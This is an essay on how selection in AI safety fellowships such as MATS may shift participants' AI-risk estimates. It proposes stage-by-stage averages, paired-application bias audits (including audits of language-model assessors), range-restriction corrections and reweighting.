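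The programme should state on the form who will see the number and promise that no assessor will, so that applicants have less reason to give whatever number seems safest. Some people will leave it blank anyway. The programme should check whether they get in at about the same rate as everyone else, because a large difference would make the averages unreliable.

Telling assessors to ignore the number probably isn't enough. *An interview with Irismar Reis de Oliveira* describes a test by Mahoney in which 75 reviewers judged manuscripts with identical experimental procedures but different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theories. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models, which marked down informal writing even when instructed not to.

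In *Preventing the ends from justifying the means*, Button, Bal and colleagues (2016) announced a pilot at a psychology journal in which editors and reviewers first judged a study's rationale and methods without seeing its results, so that the results couldn't sway them. Assessors can similarly judge an applicant's reasoning without seeing the final risk estimate, though an essay about AI risk will often reveal it.

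### Comparing averages at each stage

After the offers go out, whoever holds the estimates converts them to log-odds and averages them for everyone who reached each stage. These are invented figures for a fellowship with 1,000 applicants:

| Stage | People | Centre of risk estimates | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 5% | |
| Passed the essay stage | 300 | 7% | +0.36 |
| Stayed in for the interview | 240 | 8% | +0.14 |
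| Got an offer | 60 | 9% | +0.13 |
| Accepted the offer | 50 | 10% | +0.12 |

The essay accounts for about half of the shift, so the organisers should look at it first. About a third of the shift comes from the 60 people who dropped out before the interview and the 10 who declined an offer. Without separate rows for these two groups, the organisers would blame the interviewers for decisions the applicants made themselves.

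Withdrawals can outnumber rejections. *Predictors of success in hiring CEA's full stack engineer* reports that the Centre for Effective Altruism interviewed 48 people and rejected three, but ten of the 45 who passed dropped out before the trial task. *Applying to MATS* calls it "a feature and not a bug" that some very capable people decide against the fellowship. That may be right, but only applicants' estimates of AI risk would show whether the people who decide against it are mostly sceptics.

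To see whether a shift could be due to chance, the organisers can have a computer draw 60 people at random from the 1,000 applicants, average their estimates, and repeat this 10,000 times. If only 100 of the random groups are as far from the applicants' average as the real group, chance is a poor explanation.

### How many fellows it takes

Small programmes will often miss a real effect. Suppose a screen shifts risk estimates by 0.3 standard deviations. With the spread used in earlier examples, this moves the centre from 5% to nearly 8%. A programme with many more applicants than places has about a 90% chance of getting a statistically significant result if it admits 120 people, but under 40% if it admits 30.

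This is because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. The error is about 0.09 standard deviations for 120 people and 0.18 for 30, and a shift has to be roughly twice the error to stand out. A programme that admits 30 people can reliably detect only shifts of about 0.5 standard deviations, which would double a central estimate of 5%. So if a small fellowship checks and finds no significant shift, that is weak reassurance.

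Such a programme could raise its chance of detecting the smaller shift to about 80% by combining three cohorts, as long as it kept the question and the screen the same. It could also concentrate on its early stages. In the invented fellowship, 300 people passed the essay stage, which is enough for this check.

### Sending assessors paired applications

A shift in the averages doesn't show that assessors treated anyone unfairly, because openness and worry may go together among the applicants. To test equal treatment, a programme can give assessors pairs of applications that are identical except for the stated risk estimate. One version says the applicant puts the risk at 1%, and the other says 30%. (The assessors have to see the number in this test, even though the programme hides it the rest of the time.)

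Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this design in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* to test 14 language models for racial bias. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of invented job candidates. The two candidates in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The model had to say yes or no to each candidate separately. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points.

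A programme that uses a language model as an assessor should therefore repeat the test whenever it changes the model, since even the direction of the bias may change. This matters for MATS, which used language models for its first screen and for scoring applications in summer 2026.

If an assessor passes both versions of an application, or rejects both, the pair says nothing about bias. Only the pairs with different decisions count. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the 30% version passes and *c* the number in which only the 1% version does. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used, calculates

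(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

and a result above 3.84 would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. Suppose a programme sends out 200 pairs and gets different decisions on 40 of them, with *b* at 28 and *c* at 12. The result is 225/40, or 5.6, so the assessors probably do favour the higher estimate. If the split were 24 to 16, the result would be only 1.2.

A programme can cheaply run thousands of pairs through a language model. Human assessors take longer and would notice if they saw both versions, so each should see only one. It is also fairer to tell them in advance that some of the year's applications will be tests. To learn more from fewer pairs, the programme can compare marks instead of decisions. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) warns against comparing marks by their ratio, which ignores how close the applicant was to the pass mark.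 With a pass mark of 7.8, a fall from 8.0 to 7.6 changes the decision, but a proportionally much larger fall from 5.0 to 4.0 does not.

The rest of the wording has to stay the same too. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found preferences that had nothing to do with the quality of the candidate. The models' styles differ a lot. GPT-5 used an average of 44 commas per letter, compared with 18 for GPT-4o-mini. If an organiser asked a chatbot to rewrite the whole application from a sceptic's point of view, instead of changing one sentence, the assessor might be reacting to the new style rather than the new view.

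Separate marks for each quality are worth recording. *Judging Job Applicants by Their Politics*, by Sinclair, Nilsson and Agerström, reports an experiment with 973 employed people in which both Democrats and Republicans discriminated against applicants from the other party. The effect was small for ratings of competence, moderate for hiring, and large for warmth and willingness to cooperate. If views on AI risk affect assessors the way politics does, the mark for "team fit" will show more bias than the mark for research ability.

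The pairs also have to reach the people who make the real decision. Researchers tested American graduate schools for bias against conservatives by sending letters to directors of graduate studies before any application, and found none. According to Robbins, in *Study Finds No Anti-Conservative Discrimination in Graduate School*, they concluded that conservatives stay away because they see universities as liberal. The National Association of Scholars objects in *A Flawed Experiment* that replies to such letters reveal little about admissions. The association isn't neutral, since it suspects bias, but its objection is sound. A fellowship would have the same problem if it tested only how politely its staff answer enquiries.

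A screen can pass this test and still shift risk estimates. An applicant who puts the risk at 1% has a harder essay to write, and swapping the numbers in a finished essay won't reveal that, so a programme needs both the paired applications and the average risk estimate at each stage.

### The nearest real data

No programme seems to have published its applicants' risk estimates stage by stage. The closest substitute is an unsigned analysis, dated 10 May 2026, of about 2,200 applications to MATS for summer 2026. Whoever wrote it had access to detailed selection records. MATS's application page describes a similar process for a later cohort, with written answers, a reasoning test and mentors who rank applicants, but doesn't mention the score that matters most for this question.

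The form asked applicants to rank AI risks. The score, from 0 to 100, measured how closely each applicant's ranking matched a reference ordering. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 804 of 2,203 people later applied to streams, which are research projects led by one or more mentors. Streams tested, interviewed or otherwise considered 519 of them and ranked 189. Being ranked did not guarantee admission, since 126 of the 189 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

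This is how applicants fared in each fifth of the scores. The last column is the fourth divided by the third:

| Fifth | Average score | Considered by a stream | Ranked by a stream | Ranked, among those considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% | 24% |
| Second | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% | 29% |
| Middle | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% | 32% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% | 39% |
| Highest | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% | 49% |

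People in the top fifth were four times as likely to be ranked as people in the bottom fifth. Multiplying the size of each fifth by the share ranked gives 17, 23, 37, 47 and 64 ranked people. Their average score, calculated from the average for each fifth, is about 77. The average for all applicants is about 69, so the shift is a little over 8 points.

The analyst also reports a correlation of 0.139 between the score and being ranked. Because streams ranked only 8.5% of applicants, the exact formula gives a shift of about 0.45 standard deviations (0.139 × 3.27) even for this small correlation. A shift that large in risk estimates would have moved their centre from 5% to about 9%.

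The analyst also reports an *AUC* (area under the curve) of 0.646. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who wasn't, with ties counting as half. A useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. You would easily see in a spreadsheet that ranked people tend to score higher, but a mentor reading 30 applications probably wouldn't notice it.

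### What the MATS score can't show

The score measures agreement with the reference about priorities, not openness or estimated risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could rank the risks exactly as the reference does, because a ranking doesn't depend on how large the risks are. A person whose estimate is 60% could get a low score if they expect terrorists to cause the catastrophe and the reference puts loss of control first. Scores and risk estimates are probably related, since people who think losing control of AI is unlikely may also rank it lower, but nobody has published the correlation. If it were 0.3, and streams selected on risk estimates only through whatever the score reflects, selection would have moved a central estimate of 5% to only about 6%.

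The association also doesn't show that the score got anyone in. The formula that decided which empirical-track applicants reached the mentors combined research skills, technical ability and soft skills, but not the score. People who know the field well may both rank its risks in the usual order and have better research to show. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the score to that formula raised the AUC by only 0.028 among the 791 empirical applicants who reached the mentors, and the margin of error just includes zero. So the score may add almost no information beyond an applicant's skills, though the data are also compatible with an increase in AUC of up to about 0.06.

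The figures don't give much support to the analyst's view that most of the association arose before mentors saw the applications. Among the empirical applicants who reached the mentors, the AUC was still 0.612, so most of its advantage over chance remained. Among people a stream had already considered, the share ranked doubled from the lowest fifth to the highest. The average score was 69 among all applicants, 73 among those considered and 77 among those ranked, so about half of the rise came at the last step. Mentors may have been responding to skill at that step too, but paired applications would be most useful there.

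The overview of MATS's selection process recommends keeping the score because it is a "cheap, effective screen". Here, "effective" means that the score predicts whom mentors choose. If mentors prefer people who share their priorities, a measure of shared priorities will predict their choices whether or not those people do better research. An applicant who disagrees with the reference for a good reason would lose marks, so using the score to reject people would screen more for conclusions than for openness.

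MATS tells applicants that the strongest candidates demonstrate "clear mission alignment", so it may deliberately prefer people who agree with its priorities. MATS could help outsiders account for that preference by asking for a risk estimate on its next form. The analysis of the risk rankings would work on those estimates with hardly any changes.

### Why results among the admitted mislead

Organisers often check a criterion by asking whether the fellows who scored highest on it turned out best. Yale University's effective altruism group did this for its introductory fellowship. Interviewers scored applicants from 1 to 5 on six qualities and admitted roughly the top 15 each time. In *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, McCurdy and Woodside ranked the fellows in four cohorts by how involved they later became, from those who dropped out and had no further contact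 to those who became the group's president. The correlations between interview scores and involvement were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07.

Everyone in the comparison had already done well in the interview. This range restriction would have weakened any correlation, so the comparison does not show that the interviews were useless.

In the summer of 2020, the group interviewed 40 people and took about 15. If interview scores had correlated with involvement at 0.3 among all 40, about as good as a typical work sample, range restriction would have reduced the correlation to about 0.17 among the fellows. McCurdy and Woodside reply that in the spring cohorts they interviewed only 22 people and took most of them, but taking 15 of 22 would still reduce a correlation of 0.3 to about 0.21.

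The cohorts were also tiny. For spring 2019, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.75 to 0.5, which is consistent with nearly anything from a harmful interview to an excellent one. If each of the four cohorts had 15 fellows, the average correlation across them is about −0.05, give or take about 0.28. A true correlation of 0.3 among the people interviewed would appear as about 0.2 among the fellows, so the data don't rule it out.

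McCurdy and Woodside argue that interviews take time and allow bias, so a group should stop relying on them for selection if two years of data show no benefit. This seems a fair practical decision, particularly for a student group that can take more people, but it isn't evidence that the scores were uninformative.

Measuring how involved the rejected applicants became wouldn't settle the question either, because the fellowship itself gets people involved. McCurdy and Woodside knew of only about three rejected applicants who later became involved, and all of them had reapplied and completed the fellowship. A commenter suggested admitting people at random across the range of scores. A lottery among everyone above a low bar would come close to this, since applicants with middling scores would be as likely to get in as those with high ones.

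The group planned to admit everyone above a baseline, as far as space allowed. Applicants had to complete the form, attend the interview, commit the time, and not say things that "seem to directly contrast with EA". The organisers took such statements as a sign that someone would not be receptive, which meant treating disagreement as evidence of a closed mind.

### When strengths make up for weaknesses

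When a programme admits people on several qualities at once, selection can hide the effect of one quality even if its range is wide. In *A ’compensatory selection’ effect with standardized tests*, Huber, Cohen and Staub looked at 540 professional basketball players, whose heights ranged from 5'9" to 7'3". Height didn't predict success, even among players in the same position. Short players had to make up for their height with other strengths, which hides the advantage of being tall.

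Huber and colleagues simulated university admissions and found that rejecting just 5% of applicants could make a worthless test look harmful. They know of no correction for this effect, though statisticians can correct for range restriction if they know how widely scores varied among all applicants. They also conclude that if a school gives weight to a worthless test, students who scored high on it should do *worse* than other students, since some of them got in despite being weak in other respects. Finding no correlation between test scores and later performance is therefore a sign that the test works.

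MATS may have had this problem with its coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that in three cohorts the test predicted admission, with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.78, but not how mentors later rated the fellows, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. The analyst recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That may be right, but fellows admitted with low scores must usually have had other strengths, so the correlations would look much the same if the test were moderately useful.

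The same records offer some evidence that strengths were making up for weaknesses. Mentors also rated each fellow's mission alignment, and better coders tended to get lower ratings in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). Excellent coders may have been able to get in with less commitment to the mission than weaker coders needed, or good coders may already have been less committed when they applied. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring commitment in all applicants, including those who didn't get in.

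Mission alignment also makes up a quarter of the overall rating, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, so these ratings couldn't fairly test whether sceptics outperform believers.

### Reweighting towards the applicants

Someone who only wants to know what applicants thought can read it off the form. It's harder to know what they would think *after* months of study, because only the fellows did the studying. Reweighting gives an estimate. You group fellows by what they believed when they applied, then count each group according to its share of the applicants instead of its share of the fellows. Here is an invented cohort of 50:

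| Estimate on applying | Share of applicants | Share of fellows | Weight | Average estimate on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 40% | 10% | 4 | 3% |
| 2% to 20% | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 12% |
| Above 20% | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 35% |

The plain average of the fellows' final estimates is 20.3%, and the weighted average is 13%. The weighted average is the better estimate of what the programme's applicants would typically conclude.

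The weighted average depends heavily on just five fellows, who started below 2% and each count four times. It is about as precise as an ordinary average of 25 people, about half the number in the cohort. If the screen had admitted nobody who started below 2%, no weighting could make up for their absence, and the programme could only give a range. For example, if the missing sceptics would have ended up between 0% and 12%, the overall average would be between about 12% and 17%.

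Reweighting also assumes that admitted sceptics react to the arguments as rejected sceptics would. This is probably false if the screen rewards both openness and belief, because the sceptics it admits are then unusually open and may be easier to persuade. The weighted average would then be too high if the teaching mostly raised estimates, and too low if it mostly lowered them. A programme could measure the difference between the two groups by paying some rejected applicants to do the reading.

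The weights can't correct for people who never applied or for fellows who don't answer the final survey. MATS's 2025 alumni survey had 123 responses, mainly from people who had stayed involved or done well. MATS says it had supported over 500 researchers by January 2026. If a survey like that asked for risk estimates, the average would also reflect selection that happened after admission.

### Discounting when there are no records

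Outsiders usually have only the final number. Suppose a survey of fellows from a programme that admits the top 10% finds that their estimates centre on 20%. You can run the ranking formula backwards to estimate the centre without the screen, but you have to guess *r*, the correlation between applicants' scores and their risk estimates. With the usual standard deviation of 1.5, an *r* of 0.1 turns 20% into about 16%, 0.25 turns it into 11%, and 0.5 turns it into 6%.

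The MATS figures give a rough starting point. A shift of 0.45 standard deviations with 8.5% of applicants ranked corresponds to an *r* of about 0.25. That was for agreement on priorities, which is close to what mentors say they want, so the link for risk estimates may well be weaker. A reader might start at 0.2, then go higher for a programme that asks for an essay on why AI risk matters and lower for one that relies on coding tests. Because this choice is a judgement, it's better to carry a range of values through the calculation than a single one.

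People also select themselves before they apply. In the earlier example, this self-selection moved the centre by 0.93 in log-odds, more than the programme's own screen did. Subtracting this as well as the screen's effect, with *r* at 0.25 for the screen, would bring 20% down to about 5%. Someone who adjusts for every possible selection effect can reach almost any number, so each discount needs a reason.

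AI company employees' estimates need a correction for selection too. If people who fear AI avoid jobs building it, the employees' average risk estimate should be adjusted upward before anyone compares it with the fellows' average. Correcting only the groups you already disagree with would be another form of the bias the correction is meant to remove.

The result estimates what a less selected group would say after the same study, not how large the risk is. If the people who passed the screen are better judges of AI than those who didn't, discounting their views loses useful information. Their record on forecasts that have already resolved would help show whether they are. A reader also shouldn't discount an experiment because of who ran it if outsiders can repeat it.

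Changes over time need less adjustment for selection than levels do. If fellows' estimates centre on 10% one year and 20% the next, and neither the screen nor the applicants have changed, selection affects both figures about equally, so it mostly cancels out of the difference. The summer 2026 cohort was the first for which MATS reviewed applications centrally instead of leaving that to each stream. A jump in estimates from the previous cohort could come from news about AI or from the new review process, and nobody could separate the two without estimates from the application forms.
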